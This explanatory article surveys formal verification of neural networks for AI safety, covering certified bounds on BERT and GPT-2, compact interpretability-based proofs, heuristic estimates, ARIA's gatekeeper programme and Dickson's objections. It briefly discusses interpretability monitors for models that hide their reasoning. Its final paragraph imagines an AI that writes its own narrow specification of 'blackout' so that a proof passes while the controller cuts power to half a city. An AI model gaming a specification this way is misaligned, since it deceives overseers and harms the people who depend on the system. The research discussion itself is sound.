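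| Model | What must stay the same | Certified | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | whether the model judges a review positive or negative | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | the next token, compared with the 20 likeliest candidates | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-2 small | the next token, compared with the full vocabulary | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | which token receives most attention in the second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% |

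The calculation for GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per sample, on inputs of only eight tokens. Its result concerns an intermediate step, so the largest model with a bound on its output is GPT-2 small. For that model, the method certified 45 of 50 cases, but only 20 when the comparison included the other 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary, which the method bounds more crudely.

A reviewer should be cautious about Zhang and colleagues' description of these results as sound. For results that span several layers, they estimated the error of a linear approximation from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor, which was 2 for GPT-2's output. The reported figures for that output are therefore closer to careful estimates than to proofs. Attacks found no counterexample to a certified result in 450 tests. The paper also includes a looser but fully analytical limit on the error that could replace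 the estimate.

The input regions are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, the change allowed in the GPT-2 small tests is at most about 7% of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbour. No other text lies inside such a region, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if a user changed a single word. For BERT-tiny, the researchers also tried a much larger region that contained five paraphrases of a sentence. Within that region, the token receiving the most attention was certain to stay the same in at most 57% of cases.

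### Properties that nobody has formalised

Even a perfect bound on the next token would be weak evidence about safety, because the model could switch harmlessly from "the" to "a", or keep the same first word and still give a dangerous answer. A safety property has to cover whole answers, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

A dual bound also needs a margin, and there is no agreed way to define one for "does not deceive". Andrew Dickson observes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Whether an answer deceives someone depends on what they already believe and how they use the answer, and neither appears in the network's output.

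A developer could train a second model to score answers for deception and use that score as the margin. The proof would then show that the answers receive acceptable scores, but it would not rule out kinds of lies that the scoring model fails to detect.

### Compact proofs

Solvers treat a network as a large set of equations and don't use information about what its parts do. Another approach starts with an explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to 151 small transformers that had learned to return the largest of a few numbers. It develops 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and compares their lengths and the lower bounds they give on a model's accuracy.

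With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A shorter one can use the fact that these models work by attending to the largest number and copying it. A simplified version, with invented figures, goes like this:

1. Calculate the attention score for each possible pair of last number and attended number, which takes 64 × 64 entries. Suppose that the largest number in an input always scores at least 5 more than any smaller one.
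2. Work out how much attention it receives. With three other numbers in the input, the share is at least e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%.
3. Calculate what the model would output if it attended to just one number, which takes another 64 × 64 entries. Suppose that the largest number alone gives the right answer a lead of at least 10, and that any other number alone gives it a lead no worse than −100.
4. Combine the two. The right answer leads by at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8.

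The proof needs 8,192 table entries instead of 16.8 million runs, but it is less precise. If the scores of the two largest numbers in an input differ by only 2, the same reasoning guarantees the largest number just 71% of the attention, and the lead could be negative. The proof then has to count that input as an error, even if the model answers it correctly. As with timeouts, the proved accuracy is the lower end of a bracket.

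Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations. An explanation that misdescribes the network leads to a weak bound, and a needlessly complicated one leads to a long proof.

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A proof based on their explanation ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations, which other researchers had considered convincing, gave no useful bound.

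All these networks are tiny. The first study used transformers with a single attention layer and none of the other layers that language models contain, and its proofs revealed nothing surprising about the models. Gross and colleagues identify a further obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights perfectly, and the proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. If there are 10,000 of them and each can shift the output by up to 0.01, the worst case is a shift of 100, far more than the lead of 7.8 in the example.

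Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. One reason is that developers need the team's methods now, to catch and investigate unwanted behaviour in models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months, such as tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

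Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, compact proofs would be easier to start. But a proof must also bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out, and knowing what most neurons do doesn't provide that bound.

### Estimates that are not proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that it might help to replace worst-case assumptions with typical ones. If the 10,000 errors in the example push in random directions, they largely cancel, and their combined effect is usually around

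√10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

The lead of 7.8 would easily survive that. The calculation proves nothing, however, because the errors might not be random.

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a general theory of such heuristic estimates in 2022. They treat quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and then revise the estimate. Suppose that two safeguards each fail on 1% of dangerous requests. The proved upper limit on how often both fail is 1%, since they might fail on the same requests. Treating the failures as unrelated gives a heuristic estimate of 0.01%. If an engineer then notices that both safeguards fail more often on requests in rare languages, the estimate goes up.

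A heuristic estimate can move in either direction as work continues, whereas an anytime bound can only tighten. A safety case therefore shouldn't use the estimate as either end of a bracket, but could report it beside the bracket, together with the independence assumption it relies on and the method's record on problems with known answers.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began to build such a record in 2024. They tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce a particular token on random inputs, when that was too rare to find by ordinary sampling. In one approach, they searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for having searched. In the other, they fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. Both beat ordinary sampling, and the first was more accurate. Neither gives a guaranteed limit, but both address rare failures,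 which ordinary tests of a language model tend to miss.

### The case for quantitative guarantees

Despite these difficulties, some researchers think powerful AI needs guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

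*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as drugs need such bounds before anyone can sell them. The talk also describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Users can run the program instead of the network, so nobody has to verify the network.

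The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on related ideas. The programme began in 2024 in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a proof. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had changed by May 2026 because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

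The programme now aims to verify what AI systems produce, such as software, chip designs and controllers for power grids, with cybersecurity as its first focus. This avoids most of the obstacles to bounding a language model. The model can be any size, and nobody needs to understand how it works, if a small, trusted program checks each product together with its proof. Some of these products could be small neural networks, for which solver bounds already work. But the approach covers only products that have a formal specification, and advice to a user generally has none.

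### Dickson's objections

Dickson doubts that proofs will soon protect people against major AI threats. One reason is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which may not match the world. Engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs didn't cover the physical landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software.

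Biology is much harder to describe. Supporters of guarantees have suggested machines that provably can't make dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would need to simulate a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Collecting the starting data would also be difficult, since mapping a millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, also considers the necessary biology far beyond current science. That speaker welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

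In a reply posted with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that the actual proposal was narrower. Preventing a machine from making listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body, because the machine's software can compare each order with the list. Supporters also point out that engineers can design new systems to make proofs feasible, instead of trying to verify existing ones.

These replies work for properties that reduce to a precise rule, but the rule protects against less than people might assume. A list of known pathogens doesn't include new ones. Someone might also order a listed sequence in harmless-looking pieces from different machines, and every machine would still meet its specification.

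Dickson's last objection is that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether it describes the model that is answering them. Ammann treats this as an open problem and mentions cryptographic methods that might help establish that a proof belongs to a particular system.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, when Dickson wrote, it was already plausible that AI would become good at proving theorems. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check, so the effort of finding a proof matters less than it did. As with a verifier's certificate, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Gross and colleagues had to devise their proof strategies themselves, but an AI system could try thousands of explanations of the same network and keep the one that gives the best bound.

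Some limits remain however good AI becomes at proving. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. If every network without a counterexample had a short proof of that fact, NP would equal co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. So some networks probably satisfy a property but have no short proof of it. It is unknown whether frontier models are like this. If much of their behaviour comes from weights with no simple structure, even an excellent prover might find only weak bounds.

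Dickson's main point about AI also still holds, because it was about modelling and specification rather than proof. Ammann similarly argues, in support of ARIA's programme, that as proving scales up, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore also developing tools for detecting hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

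Such checks matter more if the same AI system writes both the specification and the proof. If asked to prove that a power-grid controller never causes a blackout, the system might define a blackout as the loss of every power line at once. A checker would accept a valid proof of that specification even if the controller regularly cut power to half the city.
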